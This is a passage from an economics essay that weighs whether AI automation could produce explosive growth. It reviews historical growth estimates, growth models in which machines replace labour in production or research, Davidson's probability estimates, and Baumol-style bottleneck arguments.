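Both approaches depend on estimates of how fast the world grew before anyone measured it. McEvedy and Jones were candid about their population atlas: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Censuses survive from ancient China and Rome, but for most places and periods scholars work from guesses about how many people a given kind of farming could support. Later authors copy and adjust these guesses, so agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are right. The figures for the time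 before farming are worse. Hanson replaced one set of old speculations with newer estimates, including half a million people about 750,000 years ago. Roodman checked the calculation behind that figure and found that multiplying the stated area by the stated population density gives nearly ten million.

Garfinkel's critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, starts from this problem. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He then took the figures at face value and estimated ε for population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one at a time. The estimate was not significantly above zero, the value for exponential growth, until he included data up to about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight produced a positive ε, but mostly because of one data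 point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

Data from after 1750 can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or rose just once, because any lasting rise in growth produces a positive ε. Garfinkel's example is an economy with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards. The regression would find hyperbolic growth there too, although the growth rate changed only once. He therefore judged a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a long, smooth acceleration.

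He leaned towards the single transition for reasons outside the growth figures. Most of the economic historians he had read describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. It began in Britain, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made little technical progress. This fits poorly with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. Much of China's earlier growth came from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and invention played a smaller part than it does in Kremer's model. Before fossil fuels, nearly all usable energy came from plants, which roughly limited how much each worker could produce.

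Christiano replied in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years CE were too noisy to use, but thought that without them people should default to the simplest explanation, which he took to be continuous acceleration with random variation. A model with several separate eras has more parameters, and he saw no good reason for so many features of society to have changed together. He attributed Britain's lead over China to chance. A gap of a few centuries is small on a scale of millennia, and he guessed that China would have industrialised soon afterwards. Garfinkel answered that historians see almost no sign of this, and that China's population boom after 1500 came largely from American crops such as maize and potatoes.

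One of Christiano's calculations shows how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on the uncertain estimate of world output in the year 1. Suppose output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which nobody believes, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and output only doubled between then and 1500, that slower pace implies 100-fold growth over those 10,000 years. That is quite plausible, so there would be no evidence of acceleration before 1500.

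Roodman replied that Garfinkel had spent too much effort on Kremer's claim that ε equals 1. Any value above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's estimate is only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether ε is above zero was the more important question. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

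Garfinkel and Christiano reached conclusions that are more alike than their models. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has jumped twice, an observer who knew nothing else should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Christiano described his forecast from historical data as "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. The historical data can support these conclusions, but they are far too poor to show when another jump would happen, or that growth rises with the size of the economy according to a fixed rule.

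### Why the acceleration stopped

Growth in income per person in the richest countries stopped accelerating around 1900. The growth rate of total world output kept rising until about 1960, as poorer countries caught up and their populations boomed. Anyone who believes that growth accelerated over the long run has to explain why the acceleration ended.

The usual explanation is the demographic transition, the change from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives. Until the late nineteenth century, more output generally meant more surviving children. From about 1880, fertility in the leading economies fell while incomes rose, and the rest of the world followed later. Worldwide, the average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015 to 2020. One theory, from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable,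 so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

This meant that higher output no longer led to more people, and so no longer led to more researchers. In a semi-endogenous model, growth then moves towards the steady rate set by population growth. The same idea production function can therefore account for both the earlier acceleration and the steadier growth that followed. For this reason, Davidson came to trust such models more than Roodman's curve as a guide to the coming decades.

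Roodman was less satisfied with this account. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing by about 1.7% a year on average. Jones answers that more schooling and a rising share of people in research made up the difference. That fits the US figures, but it makes a century of steady growth look like the result of opposing trends that happened to balance. Roodman reasonably suspects that the steadiness is temporary.

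The demographic explanation also changes what we can infer about AI from Roodman's curve, because the curve ties growth to the size of the economy whether or not more output still leads to more people. Davidson calculates that the curve implies 7% growth in 2020, about twice the recent average, and explosive growth in 2043. Starting the curve from the actual rate of about 3.5% moves that date to around 2075. Starting from 2%, closer to growth in the richest countries, moves it to 2110 or later.

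Davidson objected more fundamentally to using the curve to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Some people had reasoned that the curve predicts 30% growth within decades, that only AI could cause it, and that advanced AI must therefore be close. But if acceleration depends on turning output into more minds, the curve has not applied to the leading economies since about 1880. It could apply again once machines can do the work of people, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen. Even then, Roodman's ε of 0.55 might not hold, because it comes from a world in which it took a generation to turn extra food into extra inventors. A factory could build machines and copy software onto them at a very different pace.

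## Why standard models predict explosive growth when machines replace labour

The long-run record does not show whether growth will accelerate again. A more direct argument is based on the models that economists built for the modern economy, modified so that machines do the work of people. Growth usually rises in these models, but how much depends heavily on which work the machines take over.

### Three arguments from one report

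One of the three arguments in Davidson's 2021 report is that AI could restore the historical loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas. Part of the evidence for that loop is Kremer's comparison of five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matches their ranking by starting population, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Geography is another possible explanation, because Eurasia also seems to have had more plants and animals worth domesticating than Australia did.

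His second argument replaces workers with machines in models of growth since 1900, as the derivations below do, so it does not rely on ancient history.

The remaining argument is that if we don't know why growth rose before, we shouldn't rule out another rise. In Roodman's data, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone in 1750 who expected growth to stay within the range observed by then would have ruled out 3%. The argument is a reason not to put the probability of explosive growth near zero, but it doesn't help us choose between a probability of 5% and one of 50%.

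### Machines that build machines

Suppose that machines can do every job in production and that technology stays fixed. A second factory needs no extra staff, so doubling the machines doubles output:

Y = A · K

Trammell and Korinek give A a concrete meaning in this case: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, then

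growth rate of K = s·A − d

This is the AK model again, so growth is steady. With s at 20% and d at 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year if a machine can build half a machine in a year (A = 0.5), and by 35% if it can build two. Growth reaches the explosive threshold when A is 1.75.

So the speed of growth depends on what it costs to build a machine that can do a person's job. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) roughly estimated this at $15,000 of computing hardware, assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software could be equally efficient. In their model, the economy divides its investment between artificial workers and ordinary capital, with no technological progress and no fall in chip prices. Growth exceeded 30% a year if the economy saved about 20% of its output, a normal savings rate for a Western country.

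This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also a credible estimate, the artificial worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation also treats wear as negligible, although its computing price assumes that a chip runs for three years. With wear of 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. On the other hand, the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so the required saving rate should be lower if AI arrives later. I think the exercise shows that 30% growth is possible without any new ideas, on assumptions that are not absurd.

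Machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1. For example, suppose one unit of labour and one of machines contribute equally and together produce one unit of output. If the elasticity is 0.5, a hundred times as many machines raise output to 1.98, and no number of machines can raise it above 2. If the elasticity is 2, a hundred times as many machines raise output to about 30, and ten thousand times as many raise it to about 2,550. Most estimates for today's economy are below 1, so the prediction depends on AI raising the elasticity above 1.

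Growth could be explosive even if machines replaced people only in making other machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines make machines without human labour, but people still help to make consumer goods. If capital's share in consumer goods is a third, and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year. That would be extraordinary, though it might not count as explosive if judged only by living standards.

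### Machines that also get better

If A rises, the growth rate s·A − d rises with it, so growth accelerates even if technology improves at a constant pace. Suppose A starts at 0.5, while s stays at 20% and d at 5%. If A improves by 2% a year, output growth begins at 7% and reaches 30% after about 60 years. If A improves by 4% a year, output growth reaches 30% after about 28 years. The growth rate has no upper limit, but this path never reaches a singularity.

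A singularity appears when machines do the research too. More machines then do more research, which raises A and so makes the stock of machines grow faster. Trammell and Korinek find that this produces hyperbolic growth for any fixed value of β, however large. The result follows from Korinek's rule about accumulable inputs, because machines alone already give constant returns and any contribution from new ideas makes total returns increasing.

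That conclusion needs machines to have an exponent of exactly 1 in production, and land gets in the way. Suppose land and other natural resources account for 5% of output, so that the exponent on machines is 0.95 once they replace all labour. If technology improves at a constant rate from outside the model, growth settles at

growth rate of Y = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

where α is the exponent on machines. With TFP growth of 1% a year, today's α of a third gives 1.5% growth with a constant workforce. An α of 0.95 gives 20%. If the resource share is 10% instead of 5%, the answer drops to 10%. This is still a huge acceleration, but it falls short of the 30% threshold, and a few percentage points of land make a large difference to it.

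Resources would be a harder limit if nothing could substitute for them. Output would then eventually grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this to limit growth soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which it reaches Earth as sunlight.

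### Machines that only do research

AI may well learn to do research before it can drive a van or repair a roof. So suppose that machines do all the research while a fixed number of people still work in production:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

If the economy saves a constant share of its output, its stock of machines grows in proportion to output in the long run. Replacing Y with K in the equation and collecting terms gives K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one third, the exponent is 1.5, so doubling technology eventually multiplies the stock of machines by 2.8. Part of this increase comes directly from the better technology, and the rest comes from the extra machines that the higher output makes possible.

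Machines do the research, so R is proportional to K. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires

λ > β(1−α), or equivalently r > 1−α

With α at a third, r has to exceed two thirds. Two examples with λ = 1 fall on either side of the line:

| | β | Exponent on A | Effect of a fourfold rise in technology |
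|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Halves the growth rate |
| r = 1 | 1 | +0.5 | Doubles the growth rate |

The first section gave a stricter threshold, r above 1, for AI research on a fixed stock of chips. The threshold is lower here because the economy also buys more machines as it gets richer.

Trammell and Korinek also give r above 1 as the condition when only research is automated, but they measure A by its effect on the efficiency of labour. With α at a third, a 1% rise in TFP is equivalent to a 1.5% rise in labour efficiency, so under this production function the two conditions are the same but in different units. Using someone else's estimate of r without checking how they measure A can therefore introduce an error of a factor of 1.5.

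Even after an economy passes the threshold, growth can take many decades to become explosive. If r = 1 and technology initially improves by 1% a year, annual output growth takes about 190 years to reach 30%. If the switch to machine researchers first raises the rate of technological improvement to 5%, it takes about 30 years. The size of that initial jump therefore matters at least as much as passing the threshold for whether growth becomes explosive this century.

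The jump could be large even where the inequality fails. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, and there is room to buy many more because computers and related equipment account for less than 2% of US output. Research could therefore speed up for years before the long-run limit appeared, perhaps long enough to learn to automate production as well.

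For the US economy as a whole, both reviews use an estimate of r of about a third. At that value, automating research alone doesn't produce lasting acceleration. If population is growing, automation raises the long-run growth rate of technology (in labour-efficiency units) only by half, from a third of the population growth rate to a half of it. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu raise the estimate of r to about 0.6, still just short of two thirds, by allowing for a decline in the average ability of researchers as the profession expanded. AI wouldn't have this problem, since a company can copy its best model.

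### Why production matters more than research

The inequality r > 1−α also applies to an economy where machines do everything, if α is the exponent on machines after they have replaced workers, which is how Erdil and Besiroglu use it. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. Inputs that the economy can't expand can therefore account for up to about a third of production, and land accounts for only 5%.

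Replacing workers in production raises α from about 0.33 to about 0.95, which lowers the required r from 0.67 to 0.05. Almost any estimate of r exceeds 0.05, so the models' prediction of explosive growth is much more certain for full automation than for automated research. The same formula explains why today's economy isn't accelerating. Davidson gives capital a share of 40% in both production and research, and finds that with present research returns the share would have to exceed 75% in both before growth accelerated.

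Trammell and Korinek order the scenarios in much the same way. Automating production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating only research has a wider range of outcomes. It is more likely to have a moderate effect, but also more likely to cause growth more explosive than automating production alone could. They attach no probabilities to these outcomes, but they argue that if machines can do all work at some fixed cost, production will eventually be fully automated, because rising wages will make even expensive robots worth buying.

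Their doubts about automated research mostly concern assumptions. Artificial researchers might work together better than human ones, as parts of one large system, which would raise λ. Or they might run short of information that only a working economy generates, in which case they would still have to wait for products to reach customers. In some models the obstacle is profit, and more research capacity doesn't remove it. A firm invests in a better product because it expects to lead the market for a while, and if rivals' discoveries come too fast, the lead is too short to pay for the research.

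### Nine objections, and what each one disputes

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. Some are reasons to doubt an assumption of the models, and others are reasons to expect a smaller or more gradual effect even if the mechanism is right.

| Objection | What it disputes | Likely to block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Assumption: AI may replace workers. Also size, if rules only delay it | Unlikely |
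| AI too unreliable or unsafe to deploy | Assumption: AI can replace workers | Unlikely |
| Land, energy and other fixed inputs | Both: which inputs can grow, and how far | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Size: gains spread over many decades | Unlikely |
| Faulty output statistics | Size, as measured | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | Assumption: r is high enough | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human workers | Assumption: AI services are as good as human ones | Very unlikely |
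| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Assumption: AI differs from them | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | Size: how far output can rise | Very unlikely |

Proponents of explosive growth dismiss the objection that research is getting harder, because their example of a $15,000 machine worker doesn't depend on new ideas. Others object that electricity and computers never made growth accelerate. Proponents answer that neither technology turned labour into an input that can be accumulated. I find this a convincing reason to treat AI separately, provided AI does replace labour.

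The objections about size are harder to dismiss because the arithmetic could support either side. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is only 12% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would be so slow or so even, because automating the last tasks would remove the tightest bottlenecks and concentrate the gains at the end. They find that land and energy would allow output to grow at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, and say this permits explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, so growth would pass 30% only in years well above the average.

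Their evidence on regulation is thin. England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban. This shows that it is hard to keep a profitable technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about whether a government can restrict one at home. They also concede that visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into acting.

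Erdil and Besiroglu think a prediction of explosive growth is still unsafe even if each objection to it is unlikely to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five objections rated "unlikely" had a 15% chance of being right, and that they were independent. The chance that all five were wrong would be only 44%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true figure is higher, because the objections tend to be right or wrong together. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will get round several bottlenecks at once.

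### The knife-edge argument

Davidson also looked for a theory that would justify the opposite forecast, that growth will stay at about 2% per person, and had trouble finding one. Most endogenous growth models, including Romer's, have a knife-edge condition. In an older model by Marvin Frankel, firms learn better methods as they invest, and growth is steady only if doubling capital per worker exactly doubles each worker's efficiency. Growth keeps accelerating if efficiency rises by more than that, and fades if it rises by less. Solow remarked that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

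Past discoveries make research easier, and using up the easy discoveries makes it harder. Davidson compares the two effects to a tennis match between a player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg, since there's no reason for them to cancel. In 2007 the economist Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of models needs a condition like this cancellation for steady growth. Davidson concluded that the steady growth of the past century is more likely to be a passing phase than he had thought, but he didn't treat this as a core part of his case.

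I think the knife-edge argument against Romer's model is weaker than it looks over the period that matters. If β is 0.1 instead of Romer's 0 and the number of researchers is constant, growth of 2% a year takes 500 years to fall to 1%. If β is −0.1, it takes 250 years to rise to 4%. With β this close to 0, growth would look steady in all the data we have. The evidence that β is far from 0 counts against Romer's model whether or not the knife-edge argument holds.

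Semi-endogenous models avoid most of the difficulty. They only require research effort to keep growing, as it did throughout the twentieth century. The parameter β can even drift over time without sending growth to zero or infinity, as long as it stays positive and doesn't rise without limit. Korinek's standard for such a requirement is whether it fits the evidence. Steady growth in research effort fits the past century but fits the coming one poorly, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow.

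Pietro Peretto's 2020 model is meant to avoid a knife edge altogether. Research would keep accelerating if the number of firms were fixed, but profits attract new firms, which spread the research more thinly. The model assumes that a firm's fixed costs rise in proportion to its technology. When Davidson asked about this assumption, Peretto confirmed that growth would not be exponential if fixed costs rose with technology to the power 0.9. The model may therefore have a knife edge after all, though perhaps a harmless one. It still slightly raised Davidson's expectation that steady growth could last.

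### The odds of explosion and stagnation

Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible. His case for stagnation rests on the semi-endogenous model without advanced AI. He gives about 75% weight to that kind of model as the explanation of recent growth. In one projection based on it, by the economist Peter Kruse-Andersen, income per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100, before accounting for slower population growth.

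In an appendix, Davidson goes beyond the "at least 10%" of his main text and gives his actual estimates for world output per person, rounded so that they don't quite add up to 100%:

| Growth before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than a decade | About 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | About 8% |
| Roughly as now, between 1.5% and 5% | About 25% |
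| Below 1.5% | About 40% |

Erdil and Besiroglu report the 30% as his estimate given advanced AI, but it already accounts for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive. His estimate given AI that can replace workers is about 60%. Theirs is about 50%, and they call anything under 20% unreasonably low. They also give even odds in their introduction that automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The two statements are consistent only if they think the automation is nearly certain.

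Davidson's 30% comes from multiplying several guesses. He puts the chance of AI that can do any remote worker's job by 2080 at 45%. He puts the chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth at 80%, which he lowered because nobody has tested these models on an economy that doesn't need workers. He also allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, leaving a 75% chance that none does. Multiplying 45%, 80% and 75% gives 27%, and other routes to explosive growth add about one point. He says that on another day he might have answered 15% or 60%.

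He had done very little research on the bottleneck figure, yet raising it from 25% to 50% cuts the estimated chance of explosive growth by 2100 from about 30% to a little under 20%.

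## Why a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold growth down

The bottleneck economists discuss most is the work that machines can't yet do. If output depends on every task in a chain, the tasks left to people limit the total, however well machines do the others. Some reviewers of Davidson's 2021 report raised this objection. Economists who make it often accept that full automation could cause explosive growth, but they expect the last tasks to take a long time to automate and growth to stay moderate until then.

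### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how an economy changes when productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece by Haydn as it did in 1800, while factories make most goods with a small fraction of the labour they needed then. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a rising share of their spending goes to an activity whose productivity has hardly improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

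A few hard-to-automate tasks can slow growth because the growth rate of total output is an average over all activities, weighted by what people spend on them. The activities that improve fastest become cheaper, and if their prices fall faster than the quantities bought rise, their weight in the average shrinks. Suppose an economy needs two tasks and at first spends equally on both. Output of one rises by 10% a year and the other by 1%, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Total output grows by 5.3% in the first year. After 25 years, the fast task accounts for only 11% of spending, and growth is down to 1.9%. After 50 years, growth is 1.1%, although output of the fast task is still rising by 10% a year.

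Computers have followed this pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that the share of US private-business income earned by computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet computers earn a smaller share of business income than they did in 2000.

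### Automation one task at a time

In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones built this effect into a model of AI in which output combines many tasks. A machine that can do a task completely replaces a person at it, but one task is a poor substitute for another. Extra welding, for example, doesn't make up for missing brakes. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is therefore below 1.

Machines can take over nearly everything in this model without any change in the growth rate. Let u be the share of tasks that people still do. If machines are plentiful in all the other tasks, output per worker is proportional to

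u^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5 this is 1/u², so halving u quadruples output per worker. The same workforce has half as many tasks to cover, so it produces twice as much of each, and half as many tasks hold output back. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output per worker grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, while the automated share approaches 100%. Philip Trammell reviewed the paper for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of evaluations published by The Unjournal. He considered this arguably the most reasonable simple account of past automation, and so a powerful argument that AI will continue the same pattern for the foreseeable future.

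The same paper lists ways that growth could break out of this pattern. It distinguishes a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, or singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. If machines do all the work of production and technology improves steadily, the result is Type I. If machines do all the research while people still make the goods, the result is Type II, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly (β below 1, with λ at 1). The paper reaches a similar result, with a similar condition, for a superintelligence that takes over research.

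In their remaining route, a singularity can occur without complete automation of anything, as long as machines do a large enough part of both production and research. Davidson's figure of 75% is based on this condition. Trammell found a mistake in the proof, and the authors posted a corrected one. He also thought they had understated the result, because it implies that β stops mattering once machines do everything, as he and Korinek also found. In their reply, they agreed with all of his and the other reviewer's points.

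They gave more space to what could block these routes. A task may be nearly impossible to automate, or machines may do it but hardly get any better at it. Either way, the task limits output even as everything else becomes abundant. In an appendix, they added that firms have less reason to invent if AI makes it easy to copy or displace a rival's invention.

The other reviewer, the economist Seth Benzell, criticised their assumption that people save a constant share of income. In his own models, saving comes from young workers' wages. Automation shifts income from these workers to older people who spend it, so the economy may build fewer machines and even end up poorer.

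### What unlimited machines would add

The tasks that are not automated can tightly limit output. Suppose ten equally important tasks each produce one unit, and σ is 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the ten outputs, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each task's output. At the start, that is 10/10, or 1. If machines make the output of five tasks unlimited, those five add nothing to the sum, and total output rises to 10/5, or 2. If machines do the same for nine tasks, total output rises to 10/1, or 10. With σ at 0.5, making the output of a share s of the tasks unlimited raises total output by at most a factor of 1/(1−s).

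For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti's formula for the factor is

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes to the tasks in question. The table gives the largest possible multiple of current output.

| σ | s = 2% | s = one third | s = 50% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 | 512 | 1 billion |
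| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

As σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rises toward 1, the limit on total output loosens slowly at first and then very fast. Once σ reaches 1, unlimited output of any one task, however minor, makes total output unlimited. The objection that a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold growth down therefore depends on σ being well below 1.

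Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so on this formula free and unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, which is a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, unlimited output of those tasks would raise GDP by about 19%.

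That small number assumes that the output of every other task stays fixed, so it leaves out what the displaced office workers do next. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as useful there as the resources already in them, output at σ = 0.5 would rise by a factor of 1/(1−s)², which is 4 for half the tasks and 100 for 90%. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the gain would rise from 19% to as much as 78%. Few accountants can become electricians in a year, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the short run, and the larger one is an upper limit for the long run.

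### Past automation and a forecast from it

Static examples can't show how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past US growth came from automation, and then ran their model forward. They used official productivity data for private business from 1950 to 2023, and mostly shorter series for five industries. No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and classify which ones machines did in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

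The model uses a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The estimates cited for substitution between capital and labour as a whole run from about 0.3 to 0.7, but the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because some of the measured substitution comes from firms automating more tasks.

With these numbers, the formula for u gives growth of about 2.4% a year from 1.7% automation. The efficiency of labour actually grew by 2.3%, so people getting better at the tasks they kept accounts for almost none of that growth. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

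The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

The forecast adds an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, and holds research spending at a constant share of output. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate measured for private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve.

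If the past continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. Whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever makes almost no difference over the next 75 years. In the computer-industry version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the normal US rate, so a real economy starting from 2% would presumably reach each stage later. Jones's slides from May 2026 show somewhat faster paths, with growth at 13% in 2040 in the computer-industry version.

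A single number, Φ, measures the strength of the loop from output to ideas to automation and back to output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, long-run growth settles at

Φ·n / (1−Φ)

where n is now population growth. The computer-industry version has a Φ of about 2. When the past continues, Φ is 0.95, and with population growth of 1% a year the formula gives long-run growth of 19%. So even their cautious forecast leads eventually to growth about twice as fast as China's during its decades of rapid expansion. It looks tame because the economy takes centuries to get there.

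Φ depends mainly on how fast firms automate. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ is about 1 if firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and about 2 if they automate 4%. If the true historical rate were 2%, even the cautious version would eventually lead to explosive growth, though still slowly.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that growth could accelerate, but argues that large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", his term for tasks that limit overall output. He raises the possibility that it took inventions as large as electricity and the internet just to keep US growth near 2% a year, and that AI is the next such invention. He still predicts, in the May slides, that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links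 delay AI's benefits but not its dangers, since an attacker has to break only one link.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's review, reaches the conclusion in its title. This fits the version in which past trends continue, but not the computer-industry version, in which growth is far above normal within a decade.

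### Bottlenecks in research

The same reasoning applies to research, where proponents of explosive growth expect AI to matter most. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. How much AI speeds up the lab's research depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

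He usually sets the strength of bottlenecks to the equivalent of σ = 0.5, and assumes that machines now do half of research tasks and take a third of the budget. If those machines became infinitely productive and people kept all their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The 1/(1−s)² formula applies here, with s = 1/3, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, with microscopes and particle accelerators no better than before, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

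Taking over human tasks matters much more. Infinitely productive machines that also took over a quarter of what researchers now do would make progress 4 times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Jones works out what a tenfold acceleration would require:

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Productivity gain needed in machine tasks |
|---|---|
| About 50% or less | Impossible at any level |
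| 60% | About 100 times |
| 80% | About 10 times |

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones argues that if more than half of human research tasks can't take place inside a computer, even unlimited numbers of such geniuses won't speed up progress tenfold. He expects that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development. Scarce computing power could limit progress in AI research itself.

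In a talk at the San Francisco Fed in April 2026, he compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Google DeepMind's GNoME system suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, which is like labelling many of the doors, but someone still has to find out whether each material is useful.

His evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how individual researchers' abilities combine in teams. The median estimate of σ across hundreds of fields was close to 0.5. The study looked at people working with other people, so it is only indirect evidence about combining people with machines. His other evidence is more direct. Computers made regression analysis almost effortless, but progress in economics did not speed up to match.

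These multiples apply only at first, because the growth rate falls back if β is above 0. Baumol's effect in the wider economy also limits the growth that comes from faster research in some fields. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

### Ways past the bottleneck

A ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast the economy can approach it. If output rose tenfold over eight years, it would grow by 33% a year, which counts as explosive even if growth then stopped. But this argument works only if the one-off gain is large. Spread over ten years, a 19% gain from automating cognitive work would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, and a 78% gain would add about 6. Explosive growth of this kind would need machines to take over most physical work as well.

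New goods might also draw spending away from the bottleneck. A recording, for example, lets people hear a quartet without hiring one, and it needs no extra musicians for each new listener. If AI leads to enough new products that machines can make on their own, and people like them as well as the old ones, the scarce human tasks would no longer hold growth down. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of doing them, as when a tractor replaces an ox. They explored a version with new varieties of goods and found that it gave many of the same results, but left a proper treatment for later work. The history of computers gives some reason to doubt that new goods would remove the bottleneck, since computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000 despite many new digital products.

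Another criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model is that research can't be directed at the tasks that hold up production. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, firms would direct research at the bottleneck tasks because improving those pays best. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers that companies can build in any number, and allowing AI to help people with a task before it replaces them. This help would matter most if some tasks stay human forever, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by judgement. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

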